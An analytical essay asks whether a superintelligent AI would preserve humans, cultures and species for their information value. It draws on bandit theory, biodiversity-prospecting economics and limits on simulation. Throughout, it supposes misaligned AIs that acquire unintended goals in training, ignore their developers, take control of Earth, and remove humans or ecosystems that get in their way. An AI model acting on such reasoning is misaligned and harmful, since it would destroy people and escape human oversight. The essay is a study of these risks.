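The case for preserving humans gets weaker as the number of other interesting kinds of things grows. With a million types of robot, each ten times as interesting as humanity, the human share of resources falls to about one part in 100 million. That could be plenty if the AI had spread through the galaxy, but far too little if it had only Earth. Living things also need a minimum amount of resources to survive. A forest with too little land loses its species, so below a certain share the AI might have no reason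 to give it any land at all.

Much also depends on what the AI counts as a kind. A few thousand people might represent humanity well enough if it is a single kind, but the AI has a reason to keep many more if every culture is a separate kind. It might also count happy and miserable societies as different kinds, and want some of each. So a taste for variety doesn't solve the problem Alexander raised about control groups, and could make it worse.

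### Would training produce the intended curiosity?

All of this assumes that the AI values what its designers had in mind. Alexander's separate objection on Astral Codex Ten is that nobody knows how to ensure this. Developers can reward an AI for actions that seem curious and penalise it for actions that don't, but many different goals would lead to the same behaviour during training. He imagines an AI that passes every test, discovering lost Mayan cities and sending probes to Neptune's moons, and then gives some goals that it might really have:

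- It might want to know the position of every atom in the solar system. Once it was powerful enough, it could destroy the solar system, because it would know everything about an empty one.
- It might be curious only about things that already exist. It could then ban people from having children, who would only complicate matters.
- It might want complexity in the technical sense, and replace humans with random noise.

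Two of these examples resemble agents that researchers have analysed. The AI that empties the solar system behaves much like Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeking agent, which prefers a dull, predictable world. The AI that seeks noise behaves like the surprise-seeking agent. The television experiments also show how such a flaw could escape notice, since an agent that seeks prediction errors can look properly curious in a maze until someone adds a television to the maze.

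Burda and colleagues, however, knew what their reward measured and expected the television to cause trouble. Alexander worries that even a well-chosen reward could leave an AI with a goal that its developers never chose and could not see.

He thinks this makes curiosity a worse first goal than obedience. Developers can already practise on AIs that follow orders, because people want to use them for office work, and it is less clear how they would practise on a maximally curious one. Musk could also order an obedient AI to be curious and tell it to stop if it started vivisecting people, whereas an AI made curious from the start might not listen.

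## How much exploration pays for a machine with some other goal?

Most goals have nothing to do with curiosity. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible cares about information only because it helps make them. But it still has to find ore, study metals and compare factory designs, so optimists can argue that any capable AI will have to keep exploring, whatever it wants. The AI has to choose between exploration (trying options to learn about them) and exploitation (using the best option it already knows).

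Yudkowsky argued in *In Praise of Boredom* (2009) that this choice does not lead to anything like the human taste for novelty. People want a steady trickle of new insights. Evolution may have given them this desire because it made their ancestors explore, but they now want novelty for its own sake, much as they enjoy sex even when they use birth control. He names boredom, sympathy and consciousness as the three human qualities whose loss would remove most of the future's value.

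A paperclip maximiser would at first put a lot of resources into looking for better ways to harvest materials and make paperclips. As the search yielded less, it would shift resources from thinking to production and use the best method it had found over and over. Yudkowsky adds that it might do much of its exploring by reasoning, without trying things out.

*Curiosity Isn’t Convergent*, a page on the *If Anyone Builds It* website, gives a larger example. An AI that wants to eat tasty cheesecake has a billion galaxies. It spends its first million years using up one of them, a billionth of what it has, to test every plausible kind of cheesecake. Then it turns the other galaxies into the tastiest kind it found.

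Such an AI could also investigate things with no obvious use. For example, it might notice that odd patches of soil occasionally hide something valuable, and decide to check them whenever doing so takes few resources. It would act as if it were curious, even though it didn't value knowledge for its own sake.

Yudkowsky's account of evolution leaves room for the optimists to be right, because training could turn an AI's useful habit of exploring into something it wants for its own sake, as evolution did in humans. According to *If Anyone Builds It*, this might happen, but the resulting drive would probably differ from human curiosity, and the AI might well replace it with a more efficient calculation.

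Some of Yudkowsky's commenters thought exploration would last longer than he had suggested. One argued that the paperclip maximiser stops exploring only because it has run out of options, and that any efficient searcher avoids repeating itself while most of its options are untried. Another, discussing whether a mind could get bored with its own intelligence, wrote that "there are always new heuristics to discover".

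Yudkowsky's argument doesn't require the options to run out, though. The AI will stop searching once the time and resources for another search would likely serve its goal better elsewhere, and that can happen while most options are still untried. So the disagreement is about how fast the gains from searching shrink.

### Two slot machines

The standard model of this problem is the multi-armed bandit. Lai and Robbins (1985), in *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules*, explain that the name comes from an imagined slot machine with several arms. Each arm pays out at random, and the player doesn't know the averages and can learn about an arm only by pulling it. The player wants the largest possible total in the long run. (Lai and Robbins suggest clinical trials as a worthier application, with treatments in place of arms and patients in place of pulls.)

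A player who always pulls the arm that looks best so far may drop the better arm after it loses its first few pulls, and never discover the mistake. The National Academy of Sciences' *Herbert Robbins* (2024) describes a simple remedy that Robbins proposed in 1952. The player pulls the arm that looks best except at certain times fixed in advance, when they pull the arm they have tried less often. These checks never stop, but they become rarer and take up a shrinking share of the pulls.

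Lai and Robbins worked out how little exploration a good player can get away with. After n pulls in total, the average number of pulls of a worse arm must be at least about

(ln n) / D

where ln is the natural logarithm and D measures how quickly the arm's results show that it isn't the best one. If a pull can only succeed or fail, and the worse arm succeeds with probability p and the best arm with probability q, then

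D = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

For arms that succeed 50% and 60% of the time, D is about 0.0204, so the player must pull the worse arm about 49 × ln n times. That is about 680 pulls in the first million and 1,350 in the first trillion. Each tenfold increase in the total number of pulls adds about 113 pulls of the worse arm. The worse arm's share of pulls falls from about one in 1,500 at a million to one in 740 million at a trillion, and keeps falling towards zero. Each pull of the worse arm gives up a tenth of a success on average, so over a trillion pulls the player loses about 135 successes out of 600 billion.

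It takes longer to rule out an arm that is almost as good as the best one. The inequalities in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) imply that halving the gap between two arms roughly quadruples the number of times the player must pull the worse one. If the worse arm succeeds 59% of the time instead of 50%, the player must pull it about 66,000 times in the first million. The share of pulls that go to the worse arm still tends to zero, because their number grows only with the logarithm of the total.

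The bound applies only in the long run, and only to methods that work well whatever rewards the arms give. A player who always pulls the same arm never explores and may happen to have picked the best one. Lai and Robbins also constructed methods that explore no more than the bound requires in the long run, and *Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems* (2015) notes that later methods keep the losses logarithmic from the start. An AI that faced this problem could therefore explore very little.

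### Patient agents explore more

An agent that values later payoffs somewhat less than earlier ones has a slightly different problem, which John Gittins solved in the 1970s. His solution gives each option a score, the Gittins index, and the agent always picks the option with the highest score. *The Gittins Index* (Scully and Terenin, 2025) describes the idea as comparing each uncertain option with an equivalent certain one.

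Their introductory example is called Pandora's box. An agent has already found a prize worth 10 and can pay 1 to open either of two boxes, but it can keep only one prize. Box A contains 14 with probability 1/2, and box B contains 18 with probability 1/5. Each is otherwise empty. A box's index is the value of the prize in hand at which the agent would break even, on average, by opening the box. The index is 12 for A, because the expected improvement, 1/2 × (14 − 12), equals the cost of 1. It is 13 for B, because 1/5 × (18 − 13) also equals 1.

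So the agent opens B first, even though its average content is only about half of A's. If B contains 18, the agent stops and never looks in A. If B is empty, the agent opens A, because 12 is more than the 10 it already has. This plan is worth 11.4 on average. It is worth looking in an unpromising box that might contain something excellent, but not in every box.

The index works similarly when the agent can use an option many times. Villar, Bowden and Wason (2015), in *Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials*, calculate it for a new treatment whose success rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%, when each patient counts for 1% less than the one before. The treatment's expected success rate is 50%, but its index is about 87%, so the agent would try it rather than a treatment it knew succeeded 80% of the time.

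After one failure the index drops to 0.70, and after two it drops to 0.57. *Rationally Biased Learning* (2017) states the general rule, which is to experiment only while the index is above the sure payoff. An agent with a reliable 60% treatment would therefore give up on the new one permanently after two failures. If the new treatment actually works 70% of the time, there is a 9% chance that it fails twice at the start and leaves the agent with the worse treatment, even though the agent followed the best possible strategy.

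More patient agents take longer to give up on an option. *A Note on the Equivalence of Upper Confidence Bounds and Gittins Indices* (Russo, 2019) shows that, if payoffs follow a bell curve, a very patient agent's index for an option is close to the highest average payoff that the option could plausibly have. The index is roughly 4.8 standard deviations above the agent's best estimate of that average if the agent looks about a million rounds ahead, and about 7.0 if it looks a trillion rounds ahead. The standard deviation here measures how unsure the agent is about the option's average payoff.

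A superintelligence might expect to last for billions of years, which would give it a strong reason to examine obscure beetles and soil bacteria before getting rid of them, in case one turned out to be extremely useful. But the bonus applies only to options the AI is unsure about. As it learns about an option, the standard deviation shrinks and the index falls to the option's real average. Patience also has a weak effect, since looking a million times further ahead less than doubled the bonus.

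### If the options never run out

The commenters' objection is stronger when the number of options is unlimited. Villar and colleagues note that new treatments can join a trial after it has started, because each treatment's index depends only on that treatment. With an endless supply of new treatments, each with an index of 0.87, the agent would abandon even a treatment it knew to succeed 80% of the time. It would stop switching only when it found a treatment with a higher index than a new one.

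The share of its time that the agent spends searching then depends on whether there is a limit to how good an option can be. Suppose an AI has a fixed number of rounds. In each round it can test a new method or use the best one it has found, and it decides at the start how many tests to make. If methods are equally likely to have any value from 0 to 100, the best number of tests is about the square root of the number of rounds, or 1,000 tests in a million rounds and a million tests in a trillion. This is far more exploration than is worthwhile with the two slot machines, but the share of rounds spent testing still falls towards zero as the number of rounds grows, because the AI soon finds a method so close to 100 that more testing would gain it little.

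Suppose there is no ceiling, and the value of the best method found doubles each time the AI quadruples its number of tests. The AI should then spend a third of its rounds on testing, however many rounds it has. If discovery works like this, Yudkowsky's paperclip maximiser would never settle into repetition, and the commenters would be right.

### If payoffs keep changing

Everything so far assumes, as Villar and colleagues' model does, that an option stays the same while the agent isn't using it. But forests and human societies change even when the agent leaves them alone. In 1988, Peter Whittle introduced a model in which every option can change at every step, whether or not the agent picks it. He called these options restless bandits.

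Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, study how much a changing world costs an agent. They compare the agent with an ideal one that always knows which option is currently best. In the worst case, the shortfall grows at least in proportion to

(K × V)^(1/3) × T^(2/3)

where K is the number of options, V is the total amount of change in their average payoffs, and T is the number of rounds. If V stays the same while T becomes a thousand times larger, the shortfall grows only a hundredfold, so the loss per round falls to a tenth. But if the world keeps changing at a steady rate, V grows along with T, and the loss per round never falls.

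An agent with more past observations can average out more of the noise, but some of those observations are out of date. Besbes and colleagues point out that this gives the agent a reason to discard old data, and therefore to explore more. In one of their examples, 64 rounds are split into four batches of 16. In each batch, one option picked at random gives a reward 75% of the time and the others 50% of the time, so what the agent learned in one batch doesn't help in the next.

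If an agent needed 100 rounds to find the best option, and the best option changed every 1,000 rounds, the agent would permanently spend 10% of its time exploring. The table compares this with the earlier cases.

| Situation | Exploration in a million rounds | Exploration in a trillion rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Two fixed options (60% and 50%) | 680 (0.07%) | 1,350 (0.0000001%) |
| Endless options with a ceiling | 1,000 (0.1%) | 1 million (0.0001%) |
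| Endless options with no ceiling | 333,000 (33%) | 333 billion (33%) |
| Best option changes every 1,000 rounds | 100,000 (10%) | 100 billion (10%) |

### Which model fits a superintelligence?

The second row seems closest for an AI with a simple physical goal and control over its surroundings. There are endless possible designs for a paperclip factory, but the laws of physics, which don't appear to change, limit how much the AI could gain by learning more. No factory can use more than 100% of the energy in sunlight, or get more than a tonne of wire out of a tonne of iron.

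Control matters because an agent can respond to change by continuing to study it or by stopping it from interfering. A farmer whose pests keep evolving can keep testing new treatments or grow the crop in a sealed greenhouse. A superintelligence would be very good at controlling its environment. If human politics or wild ecosystems kept upsetting its plans, it would have a reason to keep studying them, but it would also have a reason to remove them, and removing them might use fewer resources.

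The last two rows fit better if the AI has rivals it can't control, such as other superintelligences, because they would keep changing and it would have to keep learning about them. They also fit better if its goal has no obvious ceiling, such as proving as many interesting theorems as possible, or if it is still at an early stage, when it has not yet secured control and nearly everything is new to it. Some experiments are also slow. To learn how a machine for moving stars would behave over a million years, an AI might have to wait that long.

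For living things, the choice of model mainly affects how long the AI's interest could last. If the second row is right, the AI studies intensely for a period and then has almost no use for new information for a very long time. The period of study might be long by human standards, since the cheesecake AI spent a million years on it. If either of the last two rows is right, the AI always wants new information, and living things could be one of its sources.

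### Exploring something and keeping it

It is only a chance, because an AI can need to explore without needing to keep any particular thing. A pharmaceutical company may search for new drugs for as long as it exists, but it doesn't keep testing every compound it has rejected. The AI in the last two rows needs a supply of new options or up-to-date facts, but it doesn't matter whether they come from a rainforest, a rival or its own computations.

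Bandit models also ignore the resources needed to keep an option available. A slot machine stays in the casino whether or not anyone plays it, so the player in the first example can return to the worse arm at any time. But a forest occupies land that the AI could use for something else. If the player had to pay rent on the worse arm, it could do better by running its remaining tests right away and then giving up the arm. When payoffs are fixed, a test today is as informative as a test in a thousand years. So an AI that kept a forest only to study it would have a reason to study it quickly and then clear it.

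An urge to explore could even give the AI a reason to replace a forest. If the AI is exploring ways to use land, the forest is already there, so exploring means trying something else.

Even a mind that loved novelty might not need much of any one thing. *In Praise of Boredom* describes imaginary aliens who get bored more easily than humans. Such aliens might look at one day of one person's life and ignore the rest of humanity.

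The case for clearing the forest after a quick study depends on the AI knowing what to test. An AI that expected to think of new questions later, and to need a living forest to answer them, would have a reason to leave the forest standing. The strength of that reason would depend on how much the AI could still learn from the forest that it couldn't learn from its records or its other forests.

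## How much information does one more species or culture add?

An AI that already had plenty of data would judge a forest or a culture by its marginal value, which is how much it adds to what the AI already has. Conservation economists have worked on the same problem since the early 1990s, because governments can't protect every species and need a way to choose.

### Weitzman's ark

The economist Martin Weitzman wanted a definition of diversity precise enough to maximise. Weitzman (1992), in *On Diversity*, builds one from the distance between each pair of things in a set:

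V(S) = max over i of [V(S without i) + d(i, S without i)]

V(S) is the diversity of the set S, and d is the distance from member i to its nearest neighbour among the others. Removing the members one at a time until one is left, and adding up each one's distance to the nearest member remaining, gives a total that depends on the order of removal. V(S) is the largest of these totals.

A species that adds little diversity while its close relatives survive can become very valuable once they are gone. Suppose a set contains humans, chimpanzees and the tuatara (a lizard-like reptile from New Zealand), and distance means millions of years since the last common ancestor. Humans and chimpanzees are about 7 apart, and each is about 320 from the tuatara, so the set's diversity is 320 + 7 = 327. Losing either humans or chimpanzees would reduce it by only 7, because the other would remain, but losing both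 would reduce it by 327.

Weitzman applied this theory to cranes in *What to Preserve* (1993), and later looked for a simple way to rank species when there is too little money to save them all. Weitzman (1998), in *The Noah's Ark Problem*, derives a ranking that comes close to the best possible choice. Marginal Revolution's *Marty Weitzman’s Noah’s Ark Problem* (2019) explains its terms. Each species gets a priority of

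(D + U) × ΔP / C

where D is its distinctiveness, U is any value it has apart from diversity (goats are useful and pandas are cute), ΔP is how much a project would raise its chance of survival, and C is the cost of the project. A distinct species can still miss the boat. If D + U is 10, and $5 million would raise the species' chance of survival by 10 percentage points, it scores 0.2 per million dollars. A species with a D + U of only 1 scores 0.5 if $1 million would raise its chance by 50 points.

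For a superintelligence in control of Earth, C would be the land and energy it gave up, and ΔP could be close to 1 for anything it decided to spare. On genetic distance alone, humans would be poor candidates for this ark, because they have a close living relative and need a great deal of room, while a bacterium with no close relatives fits in a flask. Humans would do far better if the AI measured distance by language, technology or ideas, since no other species is close to them in those respects. The ranking therefore depends heavily on which differences the AI cares about, and Weitzman's method does not specify them.

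### The last species in a search

A species can be very distinct and still be useless to a particular agent, so economists have also asked how much a drug company should pay to keep one more species available for testing.

Suppose the company wants a single drug. Each species has a chance p of supplying it, each test costs c, and success brings a reward R. The company stops at the first success, because a second source of the same drug adds nothing. Now add one more species to the end of a list of n others. Testing it is worth pR − c on average, but the company gets that far only if all the others fail, which happens with probability (1 − p)^n. The extra species is therefore worth

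(pR − c)(1 − p)^n

(When all the species are equally promising, the extra one is worth the same wherever it stands in the list.)

The table shows the result for ten million species, a reward of one billion dollars and tests that cost $100 each.

| Chance that a species supplies the drug (p) | Average gain from testing it | Chance that all the others fail | Value of the last species |
|---|---|---|---|
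| 1 in 100,000 | $9,900 | Almost zero | Almost zero |
| 1 in 1 million | $900 | 0.0045% | 4 cents |
| 1 in 5 million | $100 | 13.5% | $13.50 |
| 1 in 100 million | −$90 | 90% | Zero, because it isn't worth testing |

If hits are common, the company will almost certainly find the drug before it reaches the last species. Resources for the Future's *Biodiversity Prospecting* gives the example of caffeine, which is found in both coffee and tea. If hits are rare, the last species almost certainly doesn't contain the drug. The last species is worth the most between these extremes, when each species has a one in five million chance of being a hit, but even then it is worth only $13.50.

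When p is one in a million, searching the whole collection is still worth about $900 million, or an average of $90 per species, although the last species adds only 4 cents. *Investments in Biodiversity Prospecting and Incentives for Conservation* (Simpson and Sedjo, 1996) compares this to the paradox of diamonds and water. Water is essential, but there is so much of it that an extra litre is worth very little.

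Simpson and Sedjo also conclude that faster testing probably wouldn't add much to the value of the last species. A superintelligence might test species almost instantly and at almost no cost. If tests were free, the last of the ten million species would be worth at most about $37.

These figures are for only one search, and values from independent searches add up. An AI with a million unrelated questions, each with the same billion-dollar reward and the most favourable p, would value the last species at $13.5 million. So the formula gives a species a much higher value if the AI keeps thinking of important new questions that living things could answer.

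The formula also gives a second discovery no value, which understates its worth if the two drugs suit different patients. Simpson and Craft (1996), in *The Social Value of Using Biodiversity in New Pharmaceutical Product Research*, allow for partial substitutes and count the benefits to patients as well as company profits. They still find that even a catastrophic loss of biodiversity would reduce the value of drug research by a negligible amount compared with world output. But they think drug research might justify conservation in some places where farmland is worth little.

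### Why estimates ran from $21 to $9,177

Simpson, Sedjo and Reid (1996) applied this kind of reasoning to real forests in *Valuing Biodiversity for Use in Pharmaceutical Research*. They assumed 250,000 plant species, a success rate of about one in 83,000, a reward of $450 million and a cost of $3,600 per test. On those assumptions, the last species adds about $90 to the expected value of each search. With 10.5 searches a year forever and a 10% discount rate, its present value is about $9,400.

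However, an extra hectare saves only a small fraction of a species. Ecologists often estimate that the number of species in a region grows with roughly the fourth root of its area, so a region that lost 90% of its habitat would keep about 56% of its species. In western Ecuador, the richest region in the study, a hectare is worth at most $21 by Simpson and colleagues' method.

*Valuing Research Leads* (Rausser and Small, 1999) objects that nobody searches at random. Plants can't run away from insects, so they evolve chemical defences, and frogs have no shells, so many of them secrete toxins. Researchers who know this can start with the most promising organisms. In one case, researchers developed an anticoagulant after screening the venom of only seventy species of snake. A promising lead is valuable because it may save the cost of testing thousands of poor ones. In Rausser and Small's simulation,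 the best land was worth around $9,000 a hectare, which could be enough to pay for conservation.

Costello and Ward (2007), in *Search, bioprospecting, and biodiversity conservation*, tested whether better-guided searching explained the difference. They took Rausser and Small's model and changed only the order of the search. For western Ecuador, testing the most promising land first gave a value of $9,177 a hectare, a random order gave $8,836, and starting with the least promising land gave $8,455. The order hardly mattered because about 93% of the value came from the chance that this land held the only source of a drug. That chance doesn't depend on when the land is tested.

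Costello and Ward then traced nearly all of the gap to assumptions that neither side had defended:

| Change from Simpson and colleagues to Rausser and Small | Effect on value per hectare |
|---|---|
| Search 39,605 species instead of 250,000 | × 12.5 |
| Species grow in proportion to area, not its fourth root | × 4 |
| 26.4 searches a year instead of 10.5 | × 2.5 |
| Tests cost $914 per species instead of $3,600 | × 2.5 |
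| Small error in discounting | × 1.1 |
| Some regions are more promising than others | × 1.2 |
| Search the most promising regions first | × 1.04 |

Costello and Ward used a range of values from the scientific literature. Their own average for the richest region was $1.23 a hectare, or $14 if researchers could tell which species were promising and tested those first. The most favourable combination of values gave $300 a hectare.

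This supports the pessimists about land prices, but Rausser and Small also show that when species are abundant, cheaper tests *reduce* the value of a promising lead. In the earlier example of ten million species, each with a one-in-a-million chance of containing the drug, finding it takes about a million tests on average, or $100 million. A tip that one particular plant has a one-in-ten chance of containing it would therefore be worth about $10 million. If each test cost one cent, the same tip would be worth about $5,500. A superintelligence that could test everything cheaply would have less reason to value the most promising organisms, or the people who know which ones they are.

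Costello and Ward's model also gives some reason for hope, because the remaining species become more valuable as others disappear. If only 62,500 plant species were left, the average value for the richest land would be $700 a hectare. An AI that kept living things for this kind of information could therefore clear much of the planet and still have good reason to stop before clearing everything.

### Knowledge that only one culture has

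The formula gives low values largely because it assumes that many species could supply the same thing. Human knowledge may be less redundant. In a 2021 study, Rodrigo Cámara-Leret and Jordi Bascompte examined 12,495 medicinal uses of plants among speakers of 236 Indigenous languages in North America, northwest Amazonia and New Guinea. The University of Zurich's *Language Extinction Triggers Loss of Unique Medicinal Knowledge* reports that more than 75% of the uses were known in only one language. Threatened languages held over 86% of this unique knowledge in North America and Amazonia, and 31% in New Guinea. Fewer than 5% of the plants were under threat, so the knowledge could easily vanish while the plants survived.

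*The forest of knowledge under global change* (Cámara-Leret, Roehrdanz and Bascompte, 2026), a larger study, found a similar pattern in 90,536 reports of how people use Amazonian plants, from sources published between 1504 and 2023. Of the uses reported, 74% were each unique to one culture. If the threatened languages disappeared along with their speakers' knowledge, the total would shrink by 26%. The loss would be 61% if the many reports that don't name a language also came from speakers of threatened ones.

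Some of this uniqueness probably reflects gaps in the records. Half of the Indigenous groups in Amazonia are missing from the literature, and five cultures supply 47% of the reports. If researchers have interviewed one group thoroughly and a neighbouring group hardly at all, a use that both groups know will look unique to the first.

Comparisons between neighbours give very different answers. Around the border between Georgia and Turkey, where the plants and ways of life are similar, *Medicinal ethnobotany of wild plants* reports that people on the two sides share less than 10% of the medicinal uses on record. But *Ethnobotanical study on medicinal plant knowledge among three ethnic groups* found in Ethiopia that the Oromo shared about 63% of their knowledge of medicinal plants with each of two neighbouring groups. (Knowing the same plants is a looser test than using them for the same purposes,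 which may explain part of the difference.)

A unique use may also be worth little. Some remedies don't work, and two cultures may treat the same fever equally well with different plants, so counting unique uses can greatly overstate how much losing one matters. Still, these studies are good evidence that one culture's knowledge can't replace another's. An AI that kept only the few largest cultures would lose a lot of what people know about plants.

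But a superintelligence wouldn't need to keep the cultures going just to record the facts. It could interview everyone who was willing and store the answers. Cámara-Leret and colleagues' database is a step in this direction, although they note that its records are superficial for cultures whose languages have died out. An information-seeking AI would have better reasons to keep the culture itself, because interviews can miss whatever nobody thinks to ask about and can't record what a culture has yet to discover.

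### Do more species make better models?

Biological AI offers a more direct test of how much information natural variety adds. Protein language models learn by predicting missing parts of protein sequences, much as chatbots learn from human text, and genome models do the same with DNA. Developers can check whether training on data from more species improves the predictions.

The Arc Institute's Evo 2, a model released in 2025, was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA from all the main branches of life. For safety, its developers left out viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells. The model was bad at predicting those viruses, despite the trillions of letters of other DNA it had trained on.

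Basecamp Research (2026), a company that collects DNA from around the world, claims more broadly that AI models' capabilities jump as biological datasets grow larger and richer. *Scaling Laws and Architectural Frontiers in Metagenomic Foundation Models* describes training its EDEN models, which have up to 28 billion parameters, on 9.7 trillion letters of DNA. The data include 10 billion genes new to science, from a million newly discovered species. By contrast, 80% of comparable models were trained on a public database of fewer than 250 million sequences, according to Compare the Cloud's *Basecamp Research Launches Trillion Gene Atlas to Scale AI-Designed Therapeutics*. The company has an obvious interest in its conclusion, and when a dataset grows in both size and variety, we can't tell which caused the improvement. But the company is putting money behind the claim, and plans to sample more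 than 100 million further species with partners that include the AI company Anthropic.

One more species may add little, even if variety helps a great deal. Suppose a model's avoidable error falls by about 20% each time the number of species in its data grows tenfold. Going from a million species to ten million would be well worth the effort, but adding one species to the first million would reduce the error by only about 0.00001%. A species from a group missing from the data, like the viruses missing from Evo 2's, could add far more, as Weitzman's measure would suggest.

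### Designs that nature never made

Models that learned from natural sequences can now design working molecules. Rosetta Commons' *Biohub releases open source models that utilize evolution* (2026) reports that ESMFold2, from the non-profit Biohub, produced proteins that bound tightly to five disease targets in laboratory tests. Basecamp Research used EDEN to design enzymes that insert large pieces of DNA at chosen places in the human genome.

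Some designs differ considerably from anything in nature. The team behind ESMFold2 had earlier used the model ESM3 to design a fluorescent protein that matches its nearest known relative at only 58% of positions. In 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford used Evo models to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They built about 300, and 16 worked. One was different enough from every known virus that it might count as a new species. These genomes have only around 5,400 letters, compared with 3.1 billion for a human, and the researchers used a natural virus as their template.

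The models needed an enormous library of natural sequences, so evolution's results were clearly valuable. But the designers worked from the library, not from living organisms. An AI that wanted only new proteins would therefore have a strong reason to sequence every species, but a much weaker reason to keep the species alive afterwards.

### What a stored genome leaves out

A complete genetic library would also take up very little space. If ten million species had genomes averaging a billion letters, storing one genome per species at two bits a letter would take 2.5 petabytes, or about 100 large hard drives. Recording the variation within each species would take more, but much of it is small differences that compress well.

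A genome contains the instructions for making an organism's proteins, many of the sequences that control when cells make them, and a record of its ancestry. It doesn't directly describe the finished animal. A caterpillar and the butterfly it becomes have the same genome, and the sex of many turtles depends on the temperature of the nest. Development also starts inside a living egg, which contains proteins and structures from the mother. An AI with only the genome sequence would have to work out what all of this does, or build a suitable egg and watch it develop.

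Learned behaviour isn't in the genome either. Young whooping cranes learn their migration route by following older birds. When conservationists raised a new flock in captivity, the cranes had no older birds to follow, so from 2001 pilots in ultralight aircraft led them from Wisconsin to Florida. Weitzman's genetic distances would not change if the cranes lost their migration route, because their DNA would be the same.

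Relationships between species may be the hardest thing to recover from a library. Ten million species form about 50 trillion possible pairs. Most pairs never meet, but some species depend on each other completely, such as a fig and the one wasp that pollinates it. A genome may hold clues to such a relationship, but it doesn't identify the other species or show how a whole forest would respond if one of them disappeared. To find out, an AI would have to observe the living forest or, if it could, simulate it in enough detail.

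## Could simulations replace the living original?

A simulation of a forest or a society doesn't have to match the original in every way to replace it. It only needs enough fidelity, which is how closely it matches the original in the respects that matter for a given purpose. In *AI Needs Us?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Tom Dekan argues that no simulation of humanity would be good enough for an AI that wanted to learn as much as possible. His argument runs roughly as follows:

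1. A superintelligence wants to learn as much as it can.
2. Its model of humanity is a map, and the only complete map of humanity would be humanity itself.
3. The AI can therefore learn some things about people only by observing people.
4. If it destroyed humanity it would lose that knowledge for good, so it will preserve humanity.

Dekan supports the second step with Kolmogorov complexity, computational irreducibility and chaos. All three are real obstacles to something, but not always to simulation.

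### Long descriptions and long calculations

Dekan suggests that the shortest program for a person's life, with every moment and thought, might be as long as the life itself, which would give the life a very high Kolmogorov complexity. Even if that were true, it would only stop the AI from compressing its record of the life. A list of a million coin flips is just as hard to compress, but it fits in a 125-kilobyte file that anybody can copy. Lives are also much more repetitive than coin flips.

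A process is computationally irreducible if there is no faster way to find its outcome than to carry out its steps. Stephen Wolfram developed the idea by studying rows of black and white cells. At each step, each cell's new colour depends only on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 possible rules of this kind. Under rule 30, a single black cell grows into a pattern that looks random, although the rule can be stated in one sentence.

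Wolfram thinks that almost any system whose behaviour isn't obviously simple performs computations as sophisticated as any other system's. On Wolfram Science, he infers that a predictor can't be more sophisticated than the systems it tries to predict, so it has no general shortcut for predicting many of them. *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (Zwirn and Delahaye, 2011) formalises this idea, called computational irreducibility, and proves that an irreducible system's later states can't be computed faster than by simulating it.

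That theorem concerns the number of steps a computation needs, not how long they take. If a decade of human history contained a fixed number of unavoidable steps, a machine that performed them a thousand times as fast as the original would finish in under four days. Irreducibility rules out a formula for human history, but not a simulation of it. Wolfram himself concludes, also on Wolfram Science, that the behaviour of many common systems can be determined only by something like an explicit simulation. Irreducibility is therefore closer to a reason for simulating than to the obstacle Dekan needs.

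### Chaos

Chaos is a more serious obstacle, because it affects simulations as well as formulas. In a chaotic system, tiny errors about the starting point grow exponentially. Palmer (2025), in *A Deterministic Model of Free Will*, gives the formula for colliding billiard balls:

error after N collisions ≈ (l/R)^N × initial error

where l is the distance a ball travels between collisions, R is its radius, and the errors are in its direction. Suppose the ball travels 30 times its radius each time. An initial error of a billionth of a radian grows to about 0.7 radians, or 42 degrees, after six collisions. Measuring the first shot a million times more precisely would delay this by only about four collisions.

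The physicist Michael Berry used this kind of reasoning to show how small a disturbance can upset a prediction. In Dekan's version, predicting the ninth collision on a billiard table requires allowing for the gravity of a person standing nearby, and predicting the 56th requires allowing for an electron ten billion light years away. Other accounts give different figures. In Gizmodo's *The physical limit of trick shots in billiards*, the people around the table matter after six or seven collisions, and the electron calculation is for gas molecules, where the electron matters after 60. Palmer says the electron affects billiard balls after around 50 collisions.

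Disturbances to colliding molecules grow exponentially, so their initial size has little effect on how soon the molecules' motion becomes unpredictable. According to *Superdeterminism Without Conspiracy* (2023), a butterfly flapping its wings in the Andromeda galaxy makes the direction of an air molecule on Earth completely uncertain after about 30 collisions. Replacing the butterfly with one electron at the edge of the visible universe raises the number to only about 50. *Indeterminism and classical mechanics* (2026) estimates that the path of an individual gas molecule loses its physical meaning after about a hundred-millionth of a second.

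Dekan is right that no AI could work out the exact future of humanity from a scan of the present. A simulated humanity would drift from the real one and eventually have different politicians, songs and wars. An AI that wanted to know what the real humans would do would have to preserve them and wait. But few goals require that knowledge. An AI with other plans for Earth would mainly want to predict humans to keep them from getting in its way, and it would no longer need those predictions if the humans were gone.

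### Knowledge that doesn't need exact predictions

For most purposes, an AI could settle for knowing what people and forests tend to do. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) shows how to estimate the chance that most of the 15 balls on a pool table are in its left half at a given time. The method doesn't trace any of them. It works out how the probable position and velocity of a single ball change, allowing for collisions on average, and treats the balls as independent. The calculation takes no longer for 10²⁰ gas molecules than for 15 balls. (10²⁰ is a 1 followed by 20 zeros.)

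A system can also be chaotic in one respect and predictable in another. Saturn's moon Hyperion tumbles so erratically that a small error in an estimate of its rotation nearly triples every 100 days, according to figures in Berry (2001), *Chaos and the semiclassical limit of quantum mechanics*. Yet astronomers can predict its position in its orbit years ahead.

Irreducible systems can have predictable features too. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, tried, for each of Wolfram's 256 rules, to replace small blocks of cells with single larger cells, discarding detail, so that a new rule would predict the larger cells. They succeeded with 240 of the 256. Rule 146, for example, produces patterns that look random. But if each block of three cells counts as black only when all three are black, the blocks follow a much simpler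 rule, and their pattern soon settles down.

This is weaker evidence against Dekan than it first appears. Israeli and Goldenfeld's method failed on rule 30. Rule 110 was the only one of the 256 rules that they knew to be irreducible, and the simple prediction they found for it was trivial: a certain sequence of five cells never appears after the first step. An AI might likewise find that the predictable facts about human societies were mostly dull.

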